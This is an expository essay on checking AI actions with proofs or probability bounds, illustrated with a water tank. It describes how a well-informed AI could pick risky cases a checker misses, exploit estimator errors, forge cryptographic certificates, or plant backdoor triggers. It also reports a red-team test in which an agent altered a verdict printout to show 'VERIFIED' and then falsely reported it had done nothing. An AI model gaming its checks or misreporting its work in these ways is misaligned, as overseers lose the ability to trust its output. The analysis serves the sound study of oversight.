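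## Whether a valid proof protects against a proposer that knows more than the checker

An AI that proposes actions will often have information that the checker lacks. The water tank's AI might read weather reports, for example, while the checker uses only the water level, the proposed inflow and a fixed range of demand. If the certificate is a logical proof, this advantage does no harm as long as the proof's premises are true. But if it only shows that failure is unlikely, the AI can use its extra information to pick the occasions when failure is likely.

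### New facts can't undo a proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted in their tiling-agents paper that they could separate an untrusted suggester from a trusted verifier because logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, and over the next minute the inflow is 4 litres and demand is between 2 and 6 litres. Then the tank will hold between 48 and 52 litres at the end of the minute. This still follows if someone learns that a heat wave is coming, or that the AI's goal is to flood the building. New information might show that a premise was false, but it can't make the conclusion false if the premises are true.

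Probability judgments don't have this property. A 1 percent chance of unusually high demand today may be a reasonable estimate, but it may rise to 40 percent after one weather report or fall to almost nothing after another. The checker's estimate can therefore be far from the one the AI would make with more information, and the AI chooses which actions the checker sees. Similarly, even if only one car in 100 is faulty, a buyer shouldn't assume a 1 percent risk for the car that the seller is most eager to sell.

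### Picking the bad day

Suppose the tank's owners discover that demand, normally between 2 and 6 litres a minute, briefly reaches 9 on one day in 100, and they can't tell in advance which day. They decide to accept any certificate showing that the chance of failure on a given day is at most 1 percent.

The AI can save money by leaving the smallest margin the old test allowed, with level plus inflow at 16 litres. This is safe on 99 days, but on the bad day the level falls to 7 litres, below the minimum of 10. As far as the owners know, each day has a 1 percent chance of being the bad one, so a certificate for running the tank this low passes every day.

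An AI that does this on 10 of the 100 days without knowing anything about demand causes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 failures on average. An AI that knows which day is bad and includes it among its 10 causes 1 failure. The checker receives the same ten certificates in both cases, and each gives the correct probability for someone with the owners' information. But the informed AI's failure rate on the days it chose is 10 percent, ten times what the owners agreed to.

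The AI doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Electricity might cost most on hot days, when people also water their gardens. An AI that pumps as little as possible when electricity is expensive would then tend to run the tank low when demand is highest, even if it never considered demand.

The owners could treat the proposal itself as evidence only if they knew how the AI chooses, and they wanted an outside checker so that they wouldn't need to know that. If they knew, for example, that the AI always includes the bad day among its 10, they would estimate the risk of each proposal at 1 in 10 and reject it.

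### Two ways to take away the advantage

The owners can instead require every action to be safe for demand of up to 9 litres, however unlikely that is. The lowest possible level at the end of the minute is then *L* + *u* − 9, where *L* is the level at the start and *u* is the inflow. This must be at least 10. The highest possible level is still *L* + *u* − 2, which must be at most 90. The new test is

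*19 ≤ L + u ≤ 92.*

The AI may still know when demand will peak, but it can't use that knowledge to cause a failure, because every inflow that passes the check is also safe on the bad day. Allowing for a wider set of possible behaviors leaves fewer permitted actions. Here, the owners have to keep 3 more litres in reserve every minute of the year, although they need them on only one day in 100. The pump can barely meet this requirement, since a tank at its minimum of 10 litres now needs an inflow of at least 9, and the maximum is 10.

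A cheaper remedy is to have the checker choose the days instead of the AI. It could draw 10 days at random and allow the small margin only on those. The bad day has a 10 percent chance of being among them, so the owners should expect at most 0.1 failures, however much the AI knows. This keeps the risk at the level they accepted, but the AI can no longer pick the best days to save money. The remedy also works only if the AI can't influence which day is bad, as it might if it set the price of water.

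### What the bound on model errors assumes

A well-informed AI can also look for situations where the world model is wrong. If the chance of a model error at each step, *ε*, is at most 0.001, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for *n* steps, (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*, guarantees safety with a probability of at least 0.905 for 100 steps and 0.368 for 1,000.

The formula has no term for who chooses the actions, but the right value of *ε* depends on it. Suppose the tank's model was wrong in one minute out of every 1,000 while human operators ran the pumps. That rate applies to the situations the operators got into. An AI that knows what makes the model fail could create such a situation in its first minute. The formula would give a 99.9 percent chance of getting through that minute safely, when the real chance might be zero. The bound holds only if *ε* is high enough for whatever steps the policy takes, even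 if somebody who knew the model's faults chose that policy.

The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, or at least that the risk at each step stays below *ε* when the model has been right so far. Suppose exactly one of the next 1,000 steps will go wrong, with each equally likely. The risk at each step is 0.001, but an error is certain within the 1,000 steps. Without the assumption, adding up the risks still gives a guarantee of 1 − *nε*, which for *ε* = 0.001 is 0.9 over 100 steps and 0 over 1,000.

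Tests have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. In the extreme case, someone could plant a hidden trigger in an AI model so that finding it without inside knowledge would require solving a very hard cryptographic problem. Testers trying inputs blindly would almost certainly miss the trigger, but whoever planted it could use it at any time.

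### A checker that listens to the most worried theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a bound on risk that holds for every action the AI might propose. The checker considers many theories of how the world works and weights each by how well it predicts the data. The paper assumes that one of these theories is right, though the checker doesn't know which. Most of the theories could underestimate the risk of an action, but if the checker always uses the highest estimate, it never does, because that estimate is at least as high as the right theory's.

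Some members hold views that the data have made very implausible, so the checker needs a rule for ignoring them. Suppose it has three theories about the tank:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Risk of running the tank low for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Demand never exceeds 6 litres | 70% | 0 |
| Demand reaches 9 on one day in 100 | 25% | 1% |
| Demand reaches 9 on one day in 10 | 5% | 10% |

The weighted average of the risks is 0.75 percent, so a checker that used the average would accept the action under a 1 percent limit. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. With *α* = 0.04, the rule keeps all three theories, and the checker rejects the action because the highest risk among them is 10 percent. With *α* = 0.1, the rule excludes the third theory,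 and the checker accepts the action.

The guarantee depends on the true theory staying among those the checker considers. Misleading data can lower its weight, but a large fall is unlikely. If the theory starts with weight *p*, the chance that its weight ever drops below *δp* is at most *δ*. For example, if each theory about the tank started with a weight of one third, the chance that the true one's weight ever falls below 0.04 is at most 12 percent. So with *α* = 0.04, there is at least an 88 percent chance that the checker never underestimates the true risk, at any time and for any action. To raise that to 99 percent, *α* would have to be about 0.003, and the checker would often reject actions because of theories that are almost certainly false.

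A second result applies when the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. After enough data, the checker can use the single theory with the highest weight times predicted risk, and that theory won't understate the risk. But the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an AI that learns and changes its behavior doesn't produce data of this kind.

Both results assume that the checker's list includes the true theory with some weight from the start, and that the checker can calculate the weights exactly. People need a source of data about harm rather than a written definition of it, and the paper leaves that source to future work.

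The bound covers every action, so the AI can't get around it by searching for an action on which the theories disagree. But the informed AI can still pick the bad day, because the paper bounds the risk that the true theory would predict from the checker's data. If demand reaches 9 on one day in 100 and the checker has no weather reports, the true theory predicts a 1 percent risk for every day, including the bad one. To catch this, the checker would need the AI's information or a theory of how the AI chooses its days.

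The paper deals with one thing a clever AI might know, which is how to tamper with the measurements. For example, the theories "harm means that the tank is below 10 litres" and "harm means that the meter shows less than 10 litres" fit the data equally well until somebody interferes with the meter. With a small enough *α*, the checker will very probably keep both theories until then. If the first theory also counts tampering as harmful, the checker can refuse the first attempt at tampering. Once an attempt has succeeded, the false readings will favor the wrong theory.

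Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. Each choice earns a reward, but a reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the game. Over 10,000 games, a very small *α* made the checker reject almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, the checker rejected little and explosions were common. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories. Even a checker that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 percent risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

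Calculating the weights exactly takes too long, so a practical checker would have to estimate them with a neural network. The paper lists as an open problem how to stop the proposer from learning to exploit the network's errors. A proposer that learned to do this could pick the cases the network gets wrong, just as it could pick the bad day.

### Later work on cautious checkers

Bengio and others have since made this kind of reasoning part of a larger plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that such a system would favor simple theories that fit the data and track its own uncertainty. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider whether the network that estimates risk might itself be dangerous. They would train it only to explain a fixed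 set of data, and never reward it for the effects of its answers. To let a harmful plan through, the network would have to understate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions.

They prove that the chance of training a dangerous network is at most the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training error, multiplied by how much training favors dangerous networks over safe ones with the same error. They give reasons to expect both factors to be small but have not measured either for a real system.

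This helps us trust the checker, but it helps less against a well-informed proposer. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves out questions designed to mislead the predictor, and it acknowledges that a trained predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. An AI that proposes actions to such a checker decides which questions the checker has to answer, so it could choose one of those rare questions every time.

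In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent itself cautious. Its actual rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes that a huge loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. If its expected reward falls below a set level, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. The mentor only has to know a safe action, even if it can't recognize every dangerous one.

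They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that it won't cause a kind of event that no mentor has caused, if a short enough program could recognize the event. For example, if none of the tank's operators has ever used the contaminated second well, the agent shouldn't use it either. The part that seeks reward and the part that calls the mentor share the same beliefs, so neither can exploit information that the other lacks. But like the 2024 bounds, the proof assumes that a true description of the world is among those the agent considers. It also applies only to agents built this way, while an outside checker has to deal with whatever AI people connect to it.

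### Certificates that a clever enough AI could forge

Logical proofs lose their advantage over probability judgments if people replace the proof with something shorter. A full proof can be extremely long and may contain private information. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that AI agents instead attach a short cryptographic certificate to their actions.

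The owners write their policy in formal logic, and a program turns it into arithmetic, where 0 means true and any positive number means false. "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, "the inflow is 4 and the water comes from well 1" becomes (*u* − 4)² + (*w* − 1)², where *u* is the inflow and *w* is the number of the well. This is 0 only if both parts are true. The AI has to show that a much larger expression of this kind equals 0, and it can do so without revealing the private data.

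In many systems of this type, the checker verifies the claim by testing whether two polynomials are the same. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the checker compares them at one point picked at random from more than 10^38, it will almost certainly detect any difference. The AI has to fix its polynomials before it learns which point the checker will use, or it could choose a pair that agrees there. It does this by publishing a short code computed from them, called a commitment. Because the code is much shorter than the polynomials, many different polynomials must share the same code, and the system is secure only if the AI can't find polynomials that do.

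Valid-looking certificates for false statements therefore exist, and people rely on nobody being able to find one. A sound logical system contains no proofs of false statements, so even a very intelligent AI could not find one. But an AI that could solve the mathematical problem behind the commitment could attach a certificate that passes the check to an inflow that floods the building. Gabbay states that a certificate holds only under the proof system's assumptions and within a stated margin of error. If the AI is much more capable than the people who chose those assumptions, the assumptions could be the weakest part of the arrangement.

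AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), dated December 5, 2026, reported that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at both companies, working independently, to flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies didn't name any algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat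 to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

The statement shows that a weakness can exist for years before anyone finds it, but it doesn't mention certificates for AI actions, and outsiders can't tell whether any certificate system depends on the affected mathematics. The companies' researchers told the US government about this weakness. An untrusted AI that found such a weakness in its owners' certificate system could keep it secret, and its forged certificates would pass the check.

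Attacks by friendly researchers can also make cryptography more trustworthy. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that AI will give people real confidence in the problems that survive. Some attacks are easy to confirm. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that researchers who have fully broken a scheme can share their code so anyone can check that it recovers secret keys. A failed attack is weaker evidence about a scheme's security, because a more capable AI might succeed later.

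The tank's owners can avoid the problem by checking the full proof, which is only a few lines long. Two rival countries can't do this if they want to verify each other's data centers without revealing their own work. Even the tank's owners may depend on cryptography elsewhere, for instance if they use a secret key inside a chip to confirm that the valve's controller is the one the proof describes. An AI that could forge the chip's signature could pass off a different controller as that one without forging a proof.

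## What can be certified today, and what the checked statements say

So far, AI systems have written proofs mostly about computer programs and mathematics, where people can state exactly what they want proved. The systems got much better at finding such proofs between 2025 and late 2026, and now succeed almost every time on several standard tests. Researchers have begun to measure how often the checked statement matches what people meant.

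### Programs written together with their proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the function to return another such list whose value is the sum of the inputs.

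The model fills in the missing program and proof. A script then rejects answers that use known tricks, such as commands that make the checker accept a claim without proof, and the checker tests the rest. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

The success rates most often quoted from this benchmark are 82 percent for Dafny, 44 percent for Verus and 27 percent for Lean. They count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, so no single model did that well:

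| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus (Rust) | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

The models wrote programs easily but had much more difficulty proving them correct. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, so the model mainly has to supply hints, while in Lean it has to construct the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues thought the models scored low in Lean mostly because their Lean training had been mainly on mathematics, with much less on programs.

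The Lean figure is now well out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reused 423 of the Lean tasks, of which GPT-5 had solved 22.5 percent in 2025. The newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent under the original procedure, without reasoning before it answered. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason first, search Lean's library of proved theorems, and see its earlier attempts. It solved 60.3 percent of the tasks with a limit of ten steps per task, and 95.0 percent with a limit of 50.

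In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues used Anthropic's Fable 5 model in a system that splits a proof among copies of the model, using more than 300 copies for the hardest proofs. For each of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of Lean programs that Yao had also used, the system proved either that the program met its specification or that it didn't. Many tasks may not need such an elaborate system. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents, without purpose-built tools, solved between 93 and 100 of 100 Lean tasks.

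The programs in these tests are small, and a solution in the 2025 benchmark is usually under 100 lines. To get closer to real code, Ganguly and colleagues had an AI solve programming-contest problems in Rust and automatically translated 2,045 of the solutions into Lean. A proof about one of these programs has to deal with details that a textbook version of the program leaves out. It may have to show that no sum grows too large for the computer's fixed-size numbers, that the program never reads past the end of a list, and that every loop stops.

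One AI agent wrote statements about the programs, and another tried to prove them without being able to change them. In a sample of 2,000 statements, the system proved 52.7 percent within half an hour each. It did best on statements about edge cases, such as an empty list, proving 84.1 percent of them, compared with 31.0 percent of statements that set out a full contract for the function. It didn't disprove any of the rest, so nobody knows how many were false and how many were true but too hard to prove.

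A score like 52.7 percent is also a poor measure of how many whole programs are correct. *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole collections of related programs, gives credit only if an agent proves every specification, because the code may violate any that are left unproved.

People still have to trust the translation from Rust to Lean, because the proof is about the Lean version. Ganguly and colleagues ran both versions of each program on the same inputs and kept only the programs whose results matched, which is good evidence that the two versions behave alike.

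### How often the statement is wrong

Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. The specification was too weak in about 9 percent of them, and was a poor translation from another language in a further 15 percent. So in almost a quarter of the sample, the model had proved that its program met a specification nobody really wanted.

Suppose a weak specification for the binary-addition task required only that the result be a list of 0s and 1s. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, and the proof would be valid. Bursuc and colleagues found that models gave trivial solutions when a specification allowed them. They didn't count this as cheating, since the solutions met the specification.

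They had also used a language model to compare every translated specification with its original, but it missed the errors they later found by hand.

Specifications can also be too strong or wrong, so that the program doesn't meet them. In 2025 the company Harmonic tried the 189 VERINA tasks and, according to scores that Ganguly and colleagues collected, proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23. In those 23 cases, about 12 percent of the tasks, either the specification or the program supplied with it contained a mistake. The rate was much lower in NTP4VC, a set of 600 statements from industrial verification work. Ganguly and colleagues proved 588 of them, disproved 9 and left 3 unsettled.

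False statements are easier to catch than weak ones, because the proof attempt fails and the prover may find a counterexample. A weak statement is true and often easier to prove than the intended one, so the check reveals no problem. Weak specifications are therefore probably more common among solved tasks than among all tasks, and Bursuc and colleagues looked only at solved ones.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to specifications that engineers write carefully. AI translated many of the specifications in the 2025 benchmark, and Yao left out several groups of tasks because AI had produced their specifications from documentation or ordinary code, or because some had come from public code collections. Still, about one statement in eight was false even in VERINA, a small set that researchers put together by hand.

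### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that existing programs build on. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. This kind of work had previously taken engineers years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

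Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reports a proof that test programs built from one library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This property is similar to what Necula and Lee's kernel required of packet filters, and it rules out a kind of bug that attackers often exploit.

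The statement covers only test programs that use the library, and other programs might use it differently. The test programs are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time, so the proof doesn't cover errors that arise when two parts of a program use the same memory at once. It also doesn't cover inputs above the size limit. Engineers who want to rely on the proof have to judge whether these limits matter for their own systems. A proof that a program never misuses memory doesn't show that its results are correct.

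Even so, this is a large change in what people can practically verify. The 2025 benchmark tested models on exercises, while Claude produced these proofs for 123 libraries already in use, all in one project.

### Checkers built by untrusted AI

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream, and thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker.

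This is a good description of Lean, where a small program checks every step. Verus instead turns a program and its specification into a series of logical questions about whether the program can ever break the specification. It sends these to a solver called z3 and accepts the program if every answer is "no". People could check a "yes" that came with an example by trying the example themselves, but a "no" gives them nothing to inspect, and z3 is a large program in which researchers have found dozens of bugs that produced wrong answers.

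*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, dealt with this problem. They changed z3 to write a certificate with each "no" answer and built programs to check the certificates. They wrote about 45,000 lines for Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or the proofs.

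For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. They proved a statement of this form about each:

*If the checker accepts a certificate, then the solver's answer is correct.*

The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 answers that Verus needed to verify 20 Rust packages. Three of the packages were the new Rust checkers themselves, so the farm of agents no longer had to trust z3's answers about the farm's own tools. Checking took about as long as Verus's original verification. But the other 17 packages were small examples that Philipp or the agents had written, so the result doesn't show how many answers the method could certify for other people's software.

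People still have to trust several large pieces of software, including Isabelle's core, the compilers, and the part of Verus that first reads the Rust program. Philipp knew of three bugs in that part of Verus, each of which lets a false claim pass as verified.

The new checkers also exposed mistakes in older tools. Three existing proof checkers had accepted proofs of false claims. One of them read numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so it took 010 to mean 8 instead of 10. Philipp also found wrong answers in five solvers. One ignored commands in its input to set aside some of the assumptions, so it produced a valid proof about a different problem that still included them.

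Philipp's agents had to rely on published standards for some specifications, and the standards contained errors too. The definition of one operation had a misplaced parenthesis. The definition of another, which converts a string of bits into a decimal number, gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs when read literally. In both cases the specifications followed what the standard's writers seemed to have meant.

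An agent's own tests can be misleading, as one step in the project shows. The agents wrote a tool to check that the questions sent to z3 had the right meaning, and it reported complete success in every round of testing. Independent reviewers, also AI agents, examined the tool six times and found serious errors in four of the reviews. In one, they got the system to report a false claim as both certified and correctly translated.

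Philipp then planted defects to see whether a dishonest agent could get a false claim approved. The proved checkers rejected every false certificate, but six gaps turned up in the ordinary code and procedures around them. For example, the system stopped agents from changing an approved specification with their editing tools, but not with a simple typed command. One attacking agent altered the code that prints the checker's verdict, so that a rejected proof could appear as "VERIFIED", and then reported that it had created nothing.

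Philipp closed these gaps, and none of the planted attacks worked afterwards. But the protections still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Earlier sections argued that people must keep a checker out of the AI's reach, and in this system they had not yet fully done so.

The specification for one checker required that it never accept a false certificate, but didn't require it to accept every valid one. A checker that secretly rejected valid certificates whenever it saw a certain trigger would have met this specification. No tool could have caught this omission either, so a person would have to notice it while reviewing the specification.

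### The mathematics proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem* explains that the agents found a case in which a fluid starts out moving smoothly and a smooth outside force acts on it, but after a finite time the equations no longer have a smooth solution. OpenAI published a written proof and one that Lean had checked.

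The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Lean's check settled whether those lines prove the formal statement, but mathematicians disagreed about whether that statement captured the informal one and about how important the result was. The prize's official description allows an outside force in a proof that solutions break down, but many mathematicians care more about the case with no such force, which they expected to be harder. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for that case too, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines.

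Some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November has about 17 million lines of Lean. But the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so mathematicians can check the statement and the definitions it uses, and use Lean to check the proof.

OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which it announced in October, was harder to judge because the statement is complicated. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's proof shows that it is, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above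 zero.

Five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, formed a committee to examine the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced," since a computer settles whether the proof is valid. They reported that in early November the committee was comparing the definitions in the Lean file with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof agreed with the informal one.

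The theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak because it didn't establish that the theory constructed in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had used Lean to prove that a much simpler theory, in which particles never affect one another, satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theories in four dimensions. That simpler theory is enough to make the statement "there is a theory that satisfies these axioms" true, so a theorem about Yang–Mills theory also has to specify that the theory is Yang–Mills.

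The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The weak statement did no lasting damage because the construction was the right one. But Lean would have accepted the theorem even if the construction had been wrong, and it took experts to see that the theorem was too weak. These experts were unusually well placed to notice, since committee member Jaffe wrote the prize's official description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Witten.

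The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work that the construction relies on, a problem that proof checkers don't test for.

Machine checking still saves experts a lot of work. In October OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, about half of them unverified. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that examined 11 OpenAI preprints without using a formal proof checker and found significant mistakes in every one. Experts have to check each step of the argument in papers like these, as well as the conclusion, whereas the Yang–Mills committee could concentrate on the definitions and the final statement.

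### Controllers for machines

A certificate for a physical machine needs a world model as well as a specification. The examples researchers have fully proved are small but not trivial. One of the best known concerns ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 neural networks made for this system. Each had 300 neurons and took in five numbers, which described the other aircraft's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

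They proved statements of this kind:

*If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".*

The proof covers every combination of numbers in those ranges, which testing could not do. For another property, the method found a counterexample, so it can also show where a network is wrong. These results cover only the network's advice. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the drone responds, what the other pilot does, and whether the sensors are accurate.

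A more ambitious certificate covers the controller and the machine together. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to control simulated systems such as a pendulum and a drone that moves only up, down and sideways. They proved that the system settles at its target from any starting point within a certain region. To do this, they also trained a certificate of the kind Ammann describes, a function whose value keeps falling until the system reaches its target.

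Six numbers describe the state of this drone: its two position coordinates, its tilt, and how fast each of these is changing. The water tank needs only one. A national power grid needs far more, and the difficulty of covering every possible state tends to rise steeply as the number grows. The proof also assumes that the drone follows certain equations of motion. Engineers have to judge whether a real drone with worn propellers, flying in gusty wind, stays close enough to those equations.

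Since its changes of plan, the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has concentrated on verified software and hardware, where the results described above are also strongest. The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed for power grids and water systems would be valuable, but its certificate would cover only how the firewall handles data, not an AI's decisions about how to run the grid.

### Agents that act in the world

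No published certificate yet covers open-ended action in the world. Nobody has proved, for example, that an AI assistant with access to the internet, a bank account and people's email will cause no serious harm. Existing certificates cover a particular program, a theorem, or a machine with few possible states. For a general assistant, researchers have neither the world model nor the specification such a proof would need.

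*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that comes somewhat closer, since it checks the actions of a language model that can do real damage within a limited setting. The model works with files on a computer but can't change them directly. It has to propose each action in a fixed format, and a small program lets the action through only if it meets a set of formal conditions, which Lean checks. Koomullil does not attempt to prove that a result is correct in the outside world, which "requires a formalization of the world."

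Koomullil tested the system in a sandbox, a closed set of files where mistakes did no harm, and added unsafe actions to the model's proposals. The checker blocked 67 percent of them, well below the 95 percent target Koomullil had set before the test. A simpler filter that looked for forbidden patterns in the text of a command blocked 28 percent. The checker also allowed every harmless proposal to delete or overwrite something, so it was not just refusing whatever looked dangerous.

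The other third of the unsafe actions got through because the conditions didn't cover what made them unsafe. After the test, Koomullil could tell from the record of these actions which conditions to add. The actions were already known to be unsafe because they had been planted for the test. In ordinary use, an unsafe action that meets all the conditions looks the same in the record as a safe one.
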